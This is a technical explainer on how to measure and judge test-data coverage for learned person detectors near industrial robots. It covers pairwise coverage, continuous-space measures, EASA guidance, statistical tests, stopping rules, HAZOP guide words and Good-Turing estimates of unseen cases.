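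The model has 11,520 combinations. A rule that wet or icy roads always show reflections reduces these to 9,216, which contain 321 different pairs of attribute values. PICT, a free program, covered all the pairs with 21 tests and all the triples with 73. Each test is a description, such as "child, night, fog", and somebody then has to film or simulate an image that matches it.

The team already had eight simulated scenarios, which covered 175 of the 321 pairs (54.5%). Starting from these, PICT added 15 tests, for a total of 23, only two more than a test set generated from scratch.

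Gladisch and colleagues also drew tests at random, to imitate driving around without a plan:

- 21 random tests missed about 28 pairs on average.
- 50 random tests missed about three.
- 100 random tests usually covered everything, but sometimes missed one or two pairs.

Random collection in a factory would probably achieve much lower coverage than drawing tests at random from a model, because rare values such as lying down appear far more often in the model's tests than in a factory hall.

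### When someone adds an attribute

The Bosch team's next experiment addresses a common situation, in which testing reveals an attribute that nobody had listed. Their road model had 15 attributes and 6,604 pairs, and a set of 420 tests covered every pair. Adding road friction, with four values, raised the number of pairs to 7,088. A new set built from scratch still needed only 420 tests, because the existing tests had room for the extra variation.

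Reusing the old tests was harder because all of them had normal friction, so PICT had to add 63 tests to cover the other three friction values. When the team instead assigned random friction values to the old tests, nine of ten trials needed no additional tests and the tenth needed one.

A factory developer can benefit from varying things that are not on the list while filming, such as the colour of the overalls, the floor covering and the time of day. If one of them later turns out to matter, like the contrast between clothing and floor in the hall with the blue floor, the developer may only have to relabel the existing images.

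### A high score for two public data sets

Gladisch and colleagues also measured pairwise coverage in two public collections of street images. They had no detailed scene descriptions, so they used the labelled object classes as attributes, each either present or absent.

| Images | Number of images | Attributes | Possible pairs | Covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, training | 2,307 | 34 | 2,244 | 89.8% |
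| Cityscapes, validation | 464 | 34 | 2,244 | 82.9% |
| AEV (Audi's driving data set) | 10,557 | 38 | 2,812 | 96.4% |

These figures give little information about how people appear in the images. An image counts as containing a person whether the person is upright, crouching or half hidden, so a data set could score 100% without a single crouching pedestrian. Many of the missing pairs are also unimportant. In the Cityscapes training set, most of them involve three labels that never change, including the one for the recording car. The lack of tunnels in the validation images is a more useful finding, because nobody can use those images to check how a network performs in tunnels.

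The study reports coverage but no miss rates, so it doesn't show whether the designed tests expose more errors. It also miscounts the triples for six attributes with 2, 2, 3, 7, 7 and 8 values, giving 9,866 instead of 1,883. The wrong number is the four-way count for the pedestrian model, so it was probably copied from there. Assessors should recalculate the number of permitted combinations themselves, because every coverage percentage depends on it.

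### Distance, light and other continuous quantities

Distance and light level are continuous. A developer can plot each image as a point, with distance on one axis and light level on the other, and measure how much of the permitted region the points cover, instead of dividing the values into bands.

The simplest way to measure coverage is to draw the convex hull, the shape a rubber band would take if stretched around all the points. *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Space-Filling Input Design for Nonlinear System Identification* (2026), a study of how to plan experiments on dynamic systems, divides the hull's area by the area of the region of interest. Four images at the corners of the region would give 100% even if the middle were empty, so the study also uses the size of the largest gap and the evenness of the spacing. *Beyond Statistical Similarity* (2023), a review of measures for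 engineering design, notes that the hull is also sensitive to outliers. A single odd image can greatly enlarge it.

For a single quantity, the hull is the range from the lowest to the highest value. In *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) measured both this range and the share of bands filled for simulated aircraft. The recorded vertical speeds spanned 87.8% of the permitted range but filled only 64.35% of its 100 bands.

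An alpha shape is an outline that can follow hollows in the data. A setting controls how tightly it fits, from one extreme where the outline shrinks to the points themselves to the other where it becomes the convex hull. *A Finite-Sampling, Operational Domain Specific, and Provably Unbiased Connected and Automated Vehicle Safety Metric* (2021) uses alpha shapes for driving data.

Another method draws a sphere around each sample and adds up the space the spheres fill. Stefani and colleagues, summarising earlier work by Hirschle and others, report that the result depends heavily on the radius and can exceed 100%. An example with distance alone shows how. Suppose the permitted range is 4 to 10 metres and the developer has images at 4, 7 and 10 metres. In one dimension, each sphere is a stretch of the line:

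- With a radius of 0.5 metres, the stretches have a total length of 3 metres, or 50% of the range.
- With a radius of 1 metre, they have a total length of 6 metres, or 100%, although nothing covers the gaps from 5 to 6 and from 8 to 9 metres.
- With a radius of 1.5 metres, the score is 150%.

The outer stretches extend beyond the permitted range, and the extra length makes up for the gaps. Cutting them off at the limits would prevent scores above 100%, but the developer would still have to justify the radius.

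Hirschle preferred density estimation, which places a bell-shaped curve on each sample and adds the curves together to show where the data are dense and where they are sparse. This method works better with many quantities and indicates where to collect more data. However, the width of the curves has much the same effect as the radius of the spheres, since wide curves hide gaps that narrow ones would show.

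Alpha shapes, spheres and density estimates also depend on how the developer scales different quantities, such as whether one metre of distance counts as much as 10 lux of light or 100. The convex hull avoids this choice, because changing the scale of an axis stretches the hull and the permitted region by the same factor. But none of these methods suits clothing, since there is no numerical distance between a vest and a full suit. Geometric measures can therefore help a developer place cameras or set light levels, but assessing a person detector's coverage still requires counting combinations.

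### Bands and values move the score

Dividing a continuous quantity into bands makes it countable, but the number of bands affects the coverage score. In the robot cell, the visible fraction has three bands, and the four sample images cover 59% of the pairs. With ten bands, the model permits 175 pairs and the same images still cover 54, so the score falls to 31%.

Changing the list of clothes has a similar effect. The car tests with dummies showed that a reflective jacket and reflective strips can have opposite effects on the same car. If the developer therefore splits the vest into two values, the score falls from 59% to 52%. Because the more accurate list lowers the score, a developer under pressure to reach a target has a reason to prefer the cruder one.

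*M$^3$-Test* (2026), which tests systems that answer questions about images, notes that the choice of attributes determines what pairwise coverage guarantees. If the robot cell's developer merges clothing and light into one attribute with six values, such as "full suit in dim light", each pair of this attribute with pose is a triple of the original attributes. Full pairwise coverage then needs at least 18 images instead of nine, and they must include a person lying in a full suit in dim light. The coverage of the four sample images drops to 41%. Merging is a good way to require more combinations of a few attributes that are likely to interact, without requiring all triples.

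The European aviation regulator, EASA, expects developers to show that their test data cover the whole operating domain. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) measures this coverage for an aviation collision-avoidance system with five variables, each divided into bands. The full model has 55,296,000 cells, one for each combination of bands. Reducing two of the variables to a single band each left 192,000 cells, of which the 1.97 million rows of simulation data filled 6,455, or 3.36%.

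One of the two reduced variables was the other aircraft's vertical speed, which never varied in the simulations. If this variable had kept its original 32 bands, the same data would have scored about 0.1% (calculated from the band counts). The team explains why it fixed the variable, and the choice is reasonable for simulations in which the other aircraft always flies level. But the score no longer reflects the lack of encounters in which the other aircraft climbs or descends.

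They then removed cells that could not lead to a collision, such as ones where the aircraft were already moving apart. That left 76,416 cells, of which the data filled 2,001. The score fell to 2.62% because more than two thirds of the filled cells had been removed. Excluding irrelevant cells is sensible because it reduces the number of tests still needed, but it doesn't necessarily raise the percentage.

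Very wide bands can hide a dangerous gap, but making them very narrow creates more cells than anyone can fill. Stefani and colleagues suggest narrower bands where a variable has more influence on safety. For the robot cell, this might mean narrow bands for visible fractions below 50%, where detectors start to miss many people, and a single band above 80%.

The choice of attributes matters even more than the choice of bands. When Cody and colleagues tested a network on rotated handwritten digits, set-difference coverage was unrelated to the network's errors until they added an attribute that changed with rotation.

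A developer can at least prevent the score from influencing the attribute model. In their study of vertical speeds, Stefani and colleagues fix the number of bands beforehand and rule out changing it to pass the test. A factory developer could fix the whole attribute model beforehand and publish it with the score, so that an assessor can recount with different bands.

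## How much coverage is enough, and who decides?

Even with a fixed attribute model, somebody has to decide whether covering 59% of the pairs is enough, or whether even 100% is. The answer depends on what the developer wants from the data, and there are three rival standards:

- **In proportion to operation.** Each kind of approach has the same share of the data as it has of ordinary work, so the measured miss rate is an estimate of the rate in operation.
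- **Weighted towards danger.** Approaches in which a miss would probably injure someone get a larger share of the data than their frequency alone would justify.
- **A minimum for every cell.** Each cell has at least one example, or at least some number *k*, however rare it is.

Suppose a developer can record 1,000 approaches to the robot arm, and there are only three kinds of approach. Each kind has a danger weight, which is the developer's estimate of how harmful it would be to miss a person approaching that way, compared with missing someone who walks past. Each kind also needs at least 30 examples.

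| Kind of approach | Share in operation | Danger weight | Set in proportion | Set weighted by danger | Evenly filled set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking past the edge of the zone | 94.9% | 1 | 949 | 159 | 334 |
| Reaching into the arm's path | 5.0% | 100 | 50 | 839 | 333 |
| Lying at the edge of the zone | 0.1% | 10 | 1 | 2 | 333 |

Each set meets one standard and fails the other two. The set weighted by danger has only two people lying down, because the developer thought the arm was unlikely to reach them. The result depends largely on the weights, which are guesses. If the developer gave a collapsed worker a weight of 1,000, the number of people lying down would rise from 2 to 144.

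A large enough data set can match the proportions seen in operation and still include the minimum number of rare cases. If one approach in 1,000 involves a person lying down, about 30,000 approaches would include 30 such cases. But if the rate is only one in 10,000, the developer needs 300,000 approaches, which at ten an hour takes more than three years of continuous operation. Staging the rare cases and keeping them in a separate set takes much less time.

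Even 30 examples are weak evidence about a cell. If the detector finds all 30 people in a random sample from the cell, its true miss rate there could still be as high as 9.5% (the upper limit at 95% confidence).

### What the aviation regulator expects

The most explicit official demand comes from aviation. In March 2024, EASA published Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning as guidance for companies seeking approval. The paper lists objectives and, for many of them, the methods EASA expects to accept, known as "anticipated means of compliance".

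The applicant first writes requirements for the data, including completeness and representativeness. To check completeness, EASA suggests dividing the input space into boxes and counting the data points in each, as a factory developer would count images per cell. To check representativeness, the applicant shows that the data were sampled independently and from the right distribution. The suggested methods include the chi-squared test. The applicant must also confirm that the test data cover the whole operating domain, and that the evaluation of the trained model covers every pair of the domain's parameters.

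EASA sets no numerical threshold for these demands. Coverage must reach "the necessary level", and EASA says that judging completeness usually takes extensive expert work, case by case. In effect, the applicant proposes and defends a level, and the regulator decides whether to accept it.

Nine images were enough to cover 100% of pairs in the robot cell. A developer could therefore meet the pairwise demand with a very small test set, so whether the test set is adequate depends mostly on the vaguer demands.

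Completeness and representativeness can also conflict. One of EASA's suggested checks for completeness is to plot the data in two or three dimensions and look for clusters and empty spaces, which may indicate gaps. But data that matches the proportions seen in operation will usually cluster, because workers mostly walk upright. The same cluster can therefore suggest both that the data is representative and that it is incomplete. EASA wants both properties in each of the training, validation and test sets, and leaves the applicant to reconcile them.

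EASA acknowledges that comparing a few parameters may be too shallow for images, because nobody can list every possible background. The same problem applies to a person detector in a factory. A data set could match the factory's light levels and distances exactly, yet contain none of the coats and trolleys that hide people there.

The rules are still developing. EASA (2026) invited comments until 12 August on a proposed Issue 03, which adds further kinds of AI and more autonomous uses. A comparison by Christensen and colleagues shows that several of the data objectives have counterparts in Issue 03 under new identifiers. In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) also lists a November 2025 proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI, and recommends matching the effort to the safety risk and the degree of reliance on the system. That principle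 is sensible, but it doesn't give a developer a number for sufficient coverage either.

### Turning the demand into a calculation

In an August 2026 study of collision-avoidance data, Stefani and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center tried to put EASA's demand for representativeness into practice. In their method, the developer first states a target distribution for each parameter, which should come from records of real operation or, failing that, from simulations, a physically reasonable assumption or expert knowledge. Every band of the parameter must then contain at least one data point before the developer compares the data with the target.

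EASA's suggested chi-squared test compares the number of data points in each band with the number expected under the target:

χ² = sum of (observed − expected)² / expected

The data fail if chance alone would produce a χ² value this large less than 5% of the time. But χ² grows with the number of data points. Suppose half of all approaches should be in dim light, but the actual share is 49.8%. With 2,000 images, the data pass easily. With two million, χ² is 32, which chance would produce about once in 65 million trials, so the data fail even though the difference is too small to matter.

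Stefani and colleagues found this with 1.97 million rows of simulation data. One parameter, the time until the two aircraft are closest, was almost perfectly uniform, as it should have been, but the test rejected it however many bands they used.

The test also has the opposite fault of passing datasets that are too small. It passes a set of only 20 images, 14 in bright light and 6 in dim, so a developer could meet this standard by collecting less data.

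Successive video frames make matters worse, because the test treats each of them as independent evidence.

Stefani and colleagues therefore use the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and doesn't grow just because the data set does. If P(x) is the target share of band x and Q(x) its share of the data, then

D(P‖Q) = sum over all bands of P(x) × ln(P(x) / Q(x))

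The value is zero if the shares match exactly. Suppose 90% of workers in operation are upright and 10% crouch, but the data contain 97% and 3%. Then

D = 0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.97) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.03) ≈ −0.067 + 0.120 = 0.053

As a cross-check, they use Cramér's V, the square root of χ² divided by the number of data points. In this example V is 0.23. They propose these ranges for the two measures:

| Rating | Divergence D | Cramér's V |
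|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Below 0.05 | Below 0.10 |
| Good | 0.05 to 0.15 | 0.10 to 0.20 |
| Moderate | 0.15 to 0.30 | 0.20 to 0.30 |
| Poor | 0.30 to 0.50 | 0.30 to 0.40 |
| Fail | 0.50 or more | 0.40 or more |

The crouching example is "good" by one measure and "moderate" by the other. Stefani and colleagues require both measures to be within tolerance, so if the tolerance were "good" or better, these data would not pass. They stress that the ranges are guidance for engineers, not regulatory limits. The study does not link a divergence of 0.15 to a number of missed aircraft or missed people.

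### What a low divergence can hide

The study shows that a dataset can fill most of the bands and still match the target poorly. The data on relative altitude filled 89.65% of the bands but had a divergence of 1.04, far into the "fail" range. Most recorded encounters had relative altitudes within 500 feet, while the target spread them over about 2,800 feet in each direction.

However, the target was the researchers' own assumption. They acknowledge that real encounters also concentrate at small altitude differences, so the failure is partly due to a poor target. A factory developer who guesses that 10% of workers crouch would have the same problem and could improve the rating by changing the guess instead of the data.

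A low divergence is also poor evidence about rare cases. Suppose one approach in 1,000 ends with someone on the floor, and the data contain no such approach. The formula doesn't work with an empty band, so Stefani and colleagues give it a share of one in a million. The divergence is then 0.006 and V is 0.03, and both are rated "excellent". The rule that every band needs a data point catches this gap, but one image among 100,000 satisfies it.

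This happens because the formula weights each band by its share in operation, which is right for measuring representativeness but not for deciding whether the data are safe to rely on. In the example with 1,000 approaches, the set weighted by danger has a divergence of 1.55 and the evenly filled set has a divergence of 0.89. Both would fail, although they may be much better for finding dangerous misses.

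The method also compares one parameter at a time, and Stefani and colleagues leave combinations to a separate completeness check.

The published values of V appear to contain an error. For the time until closest approach, the study reports a V of 0.0013. With at most 1.97 million rows, this corresponds to a χ² of at most 3.3. That is far too small for a rejection with 100 bands, yet the study reports a clear one. The figures fit much better if the software also divided χ² by 99, the number of bands minus one. In that case, the stated formula would give about 0.21 instead of 0.021 for the distance between the aircraft, and the rating would fall from "excellent" to "moderate". Anyone who adopts the ranges should first check which formula their software uses.

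### What machinery rules say about data

Machinery has no counterpart to EASA's list. The main documents deal with neighbouring questions:

- IEC TS 62998-1, a 2019 specification for sensors that protect people, concerns how well a sensor detects them and how its surroundings affect this. It does not say how many images a learned detector needs.
- ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469, describes risk factors and available methods for using AI in safety functions. As a technical report, it informs developers but sets no requirements.
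- ISO/IEC TS 22440 is meant to add requirements. According to the project entry for Part 1, DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, they will apply alongside existing functional safety standards. The comment period for the committee draft of the examples, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, closed on 11 April 2026.
- ISO 10218:2025, the revised safety standard for industrial robots, covers the safety functions that a robot and its cell need. It sets no coverage threshold for training or test data.
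- The EU Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. If sensor data control safety-related operations, the manufacturer's technical file must describe, where appropriate, the data and the testing and validation processes. The regulation sets no minimum amount.

For most machinery, the manufacturer decides how much coverage is sufficient and has to defend the decision if an authority asks. But the Machinery Regulation requires an independent body to assess safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. It is debatable whether this includes a network that no longer changes after training. If it does, the assessor will have to judge the data without an agreed threshold. If it doesn't, there may be no outside assessment before the robot starts work.

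Carmakers have more detailed guidance on the process. Under ISO/PAS 8800, engineers specify, design, verify and maintain a data set as they would other parts of a safety-related system, and they analyse how shortcomings in the data could cause harm. A factory developer could adopt this approach now, but it doesn't specify how many images are enough either.

### When to stop collecting

Without an official threshold, developers need their own rule for when to stop collecting images. The simplest is to stop when every cell has its minimum number. This is easy to check, but near-copies can fill a cell without adding much evidence. Repeated records also distorted the domain that Christensen and colleagues computed from an artificial data set. That domain's overlap with the one computed without duplicates was 0.685 out of 1, and rose to 0.936 once they merged near-identical records.

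Another rule is to stop collecting data when more of it no longer changes the result. However, a levelled-off curve may only mean that there is little left to learn from the same source.

The aircraft data used by Christensen and colleagues show that a stable result can be misleading. As they drew larger random samples of records, the domains computed from them became more alike, with an average overlap of about 0.96 at 3,000 records. A domain computed from 5,000 records and the one computed from all 622,110 each included 63% of the true domain's test conditions. A developer who saw the overlap level off would have stopped early and saved a lot of work, but more than a third of those conditions would have been missing either way.

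In a factory, the equivalent is filming the day shift for another month. To test whether the curve has levelled off, the developer needs data from a different source, such as the night shift, a maintenance stop or another customer's hall.

Many developers would probably prefer to stop collecting data when further samples reveal no new kind of failure. This rule fits the Fraunhofer team's search for difficult situations and relates more closely to safety than an image count does, but it can mislead in several ways.

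The quiet period may be too short. If a dangerous situation occurs in one approach in 1,000, there is a 61% chance that it won't occur in the next 500.

Repeated checking makes this worse. Suppose new kinds of failure keep appearing at a steady rate, with a 30% chance that none appear in a given week. A developer who stops after the first week with no new kinds of failure has a 76% chance of stopping within four weeks, although the detector is no safer than at the start.

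The result also depends on what counts as a new kind of failure. If the developer records every failure as "occlusion", "unusual pose" or "unexpected appearance", the list will soon be complete. A worker inside a machine with only his forearm visible and a worker behind a pallet would then both count as "occlusion", though they may need different remedies.

Developers can also stop when the detector passes its final test. This is sound if they run the test once. But suppose a detector has a 20% chance of passing, and after each failure the developer makes a change that doesn't improve it and tests it again on new images. The chance of at least one pass in five attempts is 67%. If the developer reuses the same images, the chance may be higher, because each change can adapt the detector to the workers in them.

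EASA warns that changing the data or the training after a failed test may invalidate the test set, so that the applicant needs a new, independent one. It also tells applicants to set the requirements for their statistical methods before choosing the methods, so that they don't justify a choice afterwards. A factory developer can likewise fix a stopping rule in advance by writing down how long the quiet period must last, where the recordings will come from and what will count as a new failure. Someone outside the team can hold the final test images. A developer who expects three rounds of improvement should set aside images for three tests.

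## What can be said about cases that nobody listed?

A developer can fill every cell of an attribute model and still know nothing about an attribute that the model lacks, because every coverage count takes the list as given. Three situations could all occur in the robot cell with its 162 permitted combinations:

- A worker climbs halfway into a machine to clear a jam. The model records that less than 40% of him is visible, but not that pipes and cables surround the visible part and break up his outline.
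- Loose stretch film from a pallet wraps around a worker. An annotator would probably enter "workwear", because the film is transparent, although its reflections may hide the workwear from the detector.
- A worker carries an injured colleague over his shoulder. The colleague is lying down, but his head is 1.4 metres above the floor and may be only 4.6 metres from the camera. The developer had declared "lying near the camera" impossible. That rule looked like plain geometry, but it assumed that people only lie on the floor.

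Unlisted cases can also be ordinary. Philip Koopman, who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years, counts anything under-represented in the training data as an edge case, including new combinations of familiar things (*Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*). His team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data contained no rain and no construction sites. His slides for a NASA workshop, *Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018), include a person whom a detector missed next to a light pole. A rack has many upright posts, but few developers would think to list "standing beside a post" as an attribute.

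### Guide words from process safety

Chemical engineers look for unforeseen faults with a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. They go through a plant part by part and apply guide words, such as "no", "more" and "reverse", to each quantity that describes the part. When they apply "reverse" to the flow in a pipe, for instance, they ask what could push the liquid backwards.

*CV-HAZOP* (Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues, 2015) applied this method to computer vision. It divided the path from light source to result into seven locations: light sources, the medium that light passes through, single objects, several objects together, the camera's optics, its electronics and the algorithm. It described these locations with 52 parameters and applied 17 guide words to each, making 884 combinations. Some combinations suggested several hazards and others none, and the final list had 947 entries. For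 example, "no" applied to an object's texture gives a uniform surface, on which an algorithm cannot match points between two images.

They then checked three data sets for stereo vision, the task of calculating distances from two camera images. Six experts judged that 289 of the entries were relevant to this task and searched the images for each one.

| Data set | Image pairs | Hazards found | Share of the 289 |
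|---|---|---|---|
| Middlebury 2006 | 26 | 34 | 12% |
| Middlebury 2014 | 23 | 57 | 20% |
| KITTI | 194 | 76 | 26% |

All three lacked many effects of the medium, the sensor and several light sources acting together. The listed hazards also affected performance. Six algorithms had error rates 1.05 to 2.23 times as high in the areas the experts had outlined as in the whole images. Error rates in randomly placed boxes of the same size were about the same as in the whole images, so the size of the areas does not explain the difference. Nobody has used this list to show the same for person detectors, but glare and missing texture probably cause errors there too.

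A follow-up paper, *Analyzing Computer Vision Data* (Zendel, Honauer and colleagues, 2017), turned the general list into 117 precise test cases for stereo vision. The team searched five families of data sets and found 48 of these cases. Another 50 appeared in none of them, and the rest were disputed or unusable. No family contained more than 16 cases. The HCI set, with about 1,000 images, contained as many cases as the Freiburg set, which has over 35,000 images, although the analysts skipped Freiburg's most chaotic scenes.

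One of the 50 missing cases is a highly transparent object that encloses an opaque one and distorts its appearance. This closely resembles the worker in stretch film, so guide words can lead a developer to a case that no data set contains. The list would be less likely to suggest the colleague being carried, because it mostly concerns light and images. A factory developer could apply the same guide words to the attributes of people. With "other than" applied to load, the developer would consider what a worker might carry instead of a box, and "reverse" applied to pose suggests someone hanging head first into a bin.

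The method doesn't show when the list is complete. Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger report in *ERCIM News* that nine experts needed a year to produce the first version. Murschitz's *Testing robustness of Computer Vision* (2018) reports that the list had grown to about 1,500 entries by the end of 2018. If entries were counted the same way both times, the first version lacked more than a third of the entries in the later one.

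### Searching the misses for a pattern

Test results can also reveal an attribute that no expert thought of. In a technique called slice discovery, a program searches the results for groups of similar people whom the detector often misses. Some of these programs group people whose images a network represents internally with similar numbers, then report the groups with many misses. This requires no list of attributes, so it could find that the detector often misses people beside posts.

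Someone still has to work out what the members of each group have in common. Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, warn that this is not always clear, which leaves the developer unsure what to film. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) tries to find groups whose members are more alike, and reports such groups among pedestrians in BDD100K, a driving-image dataset.

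Gannamaneni and colleagues take the opposite approach and start from the operating domain. CLIP, a network that matches images with text, assigns each person a value for every listed attribute. A search program then looks for combinations of values with high error rates. The results are easy to act on, but the program can't find an attribute missing from the list.

CLIP also makes mistakes, especially with people who are far away, dark or partly hidden, and these mistakes blur the result. Suppose it sorts workers into "crouching" and "not crouching". Let *p* be the share of the first group who really crouch, and *q* the share of the second who really don't. If the detector misses a share *a* of the first group and *b* of the second, then

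true miss rate for crouching workers = (*a* × *q* − *b* × (1 − *p*)) / (*p* + *q* − 1)

With *p* = 0.7, *q* = 0.98, *a* = 36.5% and *b* = 5.9%, the true miss rate is 50%, so the uncorrected figure is much too low. The formula assumes that the detector misses crouching workers equally often whether or not CLIP labelled them correctly. Gannamaneni and colleagues found that this assumption does not always hold. Both the detector and CLIP may well fail on a worker in deep shadow.

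*GH-ESD* (2025) uses a language model to propose groups of examples on which a detector might fail, including groups defined by how objects relate to each other. Other software then finds matching examples and tests statistically whether errors are more common among them. The proposals can include cases missing from the developer's list, though the language model may have little information about situations such as jammed conveyors.

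The statistical test is necessary because a search through many groups always finds some that look bad. Suppose a detector misses 5% of people regardless of what they look like, and the program examines 1,000 groups of 20 people. It will find about 16 groups with a miss rate of 20% or more by chance. A developer should therefore confirm each suspicious group with new images.

None of these programs can report a group that is missing from the test images. They could link missed detections to stretch film only if someone had already filmed and labelled several workers wrapped in it.

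### Records of near misses

Operation produces cases that nobody listed. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, requires manufacturers to track safety indicators and feed experience from the field back into engineering, according to *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024). In a factory, the controller could save the video whenever a light curtain, a motion detector or an emergency stop halts the arm while the human detector reports that nobody is there. Salay and Czarnecki cite a similar idea for cars, in which engineers run two different automated driving systems in the same vehicle and study the moments when the systems' outputs differ. A case that every device misses leaves no record unless someone gets hurt or reports a near miss.

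Accident reports from halls without a learned detector are also useful, because they often record where people were and what they were doing. A developer can read them before collecting any images.

In *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, Koopman and Wagner (2020) suggest that developers may be unable to prove before the first sale that a learned system is safe enough for its whole life. They propose that developers show that the expected level of safety is acceptable, then use experience after deployment to reduce the uncertainty quickly. They accept that the actual risk may be higher than intended in the meantime. That possibility is a good reason to keep a robot arm's conventional safeguards in place while operating records accumulate.

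### Estimating the unseen share

Statistical methods can estimate the probability that the next case in operation is of a kind absent from the data, without identifying what is missing. This probability is called the missing mass. *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) traces the problem of estimating it to Alan Turing and Irving J. Good, who worked on it at Bletchley Park in the 1940s. Biologists now use such estimates to decide how many more genomes to sequence.

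Suppose a developer records *N* approaches and sorts them into kinds. Take out one record and check whether its kind occurs among the others. It is absent only if that kind occurred exactly once. If *f*₁ kinds occurred exactly once, then *f*₁ of the *N* records would have been new to someone who had seen all the others. The next approach should be new with about the same probability, which gives the Good-Turing estimate:

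missing mass ≈ *f*₁ / *N*

If kind *i* makes up a share *pᵢ* of operation, the expected missing mass after *N* − 1 records is the sum of *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)^(*N*−1) over all kinds. The expected number of kinds that occur exactly once in *N* records is the sum of *N* × *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)^(*N*−1). Dividing the second sum by *N* gives the first, so the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by *N*, is on average a correct estimate of the missing mass after *N* − 1 records. One more record hardly changes the expected missing mass.

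If 150 kinds of person each occur exactly once among 10,000 observed people, the missing mass is about 150 / 10,000 = 1.5%. At ten approaches an hour, someone of an unseen kind would enter the zone about every seven hours.

The estimate has limited precision. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that no method can guarantee a typical error below about 0.5 / √*N*, which is half a percentage point for 10,000 people. The error is probably smaller when there are few singletons (kinds seen once). But even an estimate of zero, which results when there are no singletons, would not rule out missing kinds, because a kind that makes up one approach in 10,000 would have a 37% chance of being absent from the data.

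The records must also be independent. If a developer counts video frames instead of approaches, a worker in stretch film who approaches once can appear in 100 frames, so his kind is not counted as a singleton. The estimate could then be zero even for a data set full of people who were each seen on only one occasion.

Labelling errors have the opposite effect and raise the estimate. *NOVA* (2026), which applies the estimate to AI systems that search for new knowledge, points out that the estimate also counts invalid results and so gives an upper bound for the valid ones. The 150 singletons can be checked by hand without much work, and if 50 of them are labelling errors, the estimate falls to 1%.

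### Blind-spot mass

The Good-Turing estimate counts a kind with a single example as seen. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) instead sets a minimum number of examples, the support threshold τ. The blind-spot mass *B*(τ) is the total probability of all kinds with fewer than τ examples in the data. When τ = 1, *B*(τ) is the missing mass.

Pal and colleagues used data from body-worn motion sensors for recognising activities such as walking or climbing stairs, not for detecting people. From a public collection, they took 1,533 five-second recordings of two people doing 14 activities. They then defined the kinds more finely. Adding the tilt of the sensor raised the number of kinds from 14 to 44, and adding the intensity of movement raised it to 78. The blind-spot mass rose each time, although the recordings were the same.

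With a still finer definition and τ = 5, the blind-spot mass of their own 1,674 recordings was about 95%. They found the same figure for 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis code, and concluded that such gaps are a general property of machine learning in use.

The agreement between the two figures only weakly supports this conclusion. In the hospital data, 95% means that only about 14 patients had a diagnosis shared by at least five of the 275, which is unsurprising with so many possible codes. For the sensor data, Pal and colleagues chose how finely to divide tilt and movement, and a coarser division would have given a lower figure. They don't report whether their programs made more errors on the kinds with few examples.

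Pal and colleagues gave each kind the probability it had in the data, so a kind that never occurred got a probability of zero. Their results are therefore not Good-Turing estimates either, despite the paper's title. At τ = 1, their calculation gives a blind-spot mass of zero, whatever is missing. A factory developer who wants to estimate the total probability of unseen kinds should use *f*₁ / *N* instead.

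### What counts as a kind

The Good-Turing estimate depends just as much on the definition. The same 10,000 approaches might give these results:

| What makes two approaches different in kind | Kinds seen once | Estimated missing mass |
|---|---|---|
| Pose | 0 | 0% |
| The six attributes of the robot cell | 9 | 0.09% |
| The six attributes, the task and whatever surrounds the worker | 150 | 1.5% |
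| The exact angle of every joint | 10,000 | 100% |

Ideally, the detector would respond in the same way to everyone of one kind, but a developer can't know beforehand whether it will. Pal and colleagues note that merging kinds can only lower the result, so a coarse definition of a kind gives a lower bound. As with the attribute model, the developer should fix the definition in advance. The developer should also ask annotators to describe anything unusual in their own words. If annotators can only choose from the listed values, they will record the worker in stretch film as another person in workwear, and the worker won't be counted as a singleton.

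The estimate also assumes that the system will be used in conditions like those in which the data were collected. Forward and backward falls make up 15% of Pal and colleagues' own recordings, which can't match how often people fall in daily life. A factory developer who stages each rare case 30 times removes the singletons and lowers the estimate, even though nothing has changed in the hall. Recordings from ordinary weekdays may give a good estimate for the next weekday, but not for the annual shutdown, when fitters climb into the machines.

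### Fixing failures one at a time

Accepting that the list is incomplete, installing the detector and fixing each failure as it appears may not work. Koopman explains why in his slides with an invented example, in which a self-driving car meets an unsafe surprise every million miles and its developers test it for a billion miles. The result depends on how many kinds of surprise there are. The singleton row below is an added calculation from his figures.

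| | 100 kinds | 100,000 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Miles between surprises of any one kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Surprises during the test | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Share of kinds seen | Practically all | 1% |
| Surprises that are singletons | Almost none | 99% |
| Miles between surprises after fixing all those seen | No surprises left | 1.01 million |

In the second case, the developers fix about 1,000 faults but the car is hardly any safer. Statisticians call this distribution heavy-tailed because the many rare kinds together make up much of the total. Koopman's blog post *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) concludes that a cycle of driving, failing and fixing may never make the car acceptably safe, so the car also has to notice when it meets something new.

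Good-Turing can help distinguish the two cases. If a factory developer applies it to the detector's misses alone, *f*₁ / *N* estimates the probability that the next miss will be of a new kind. When almost every miss is of a new kind, fixing them one by one will achieve little.

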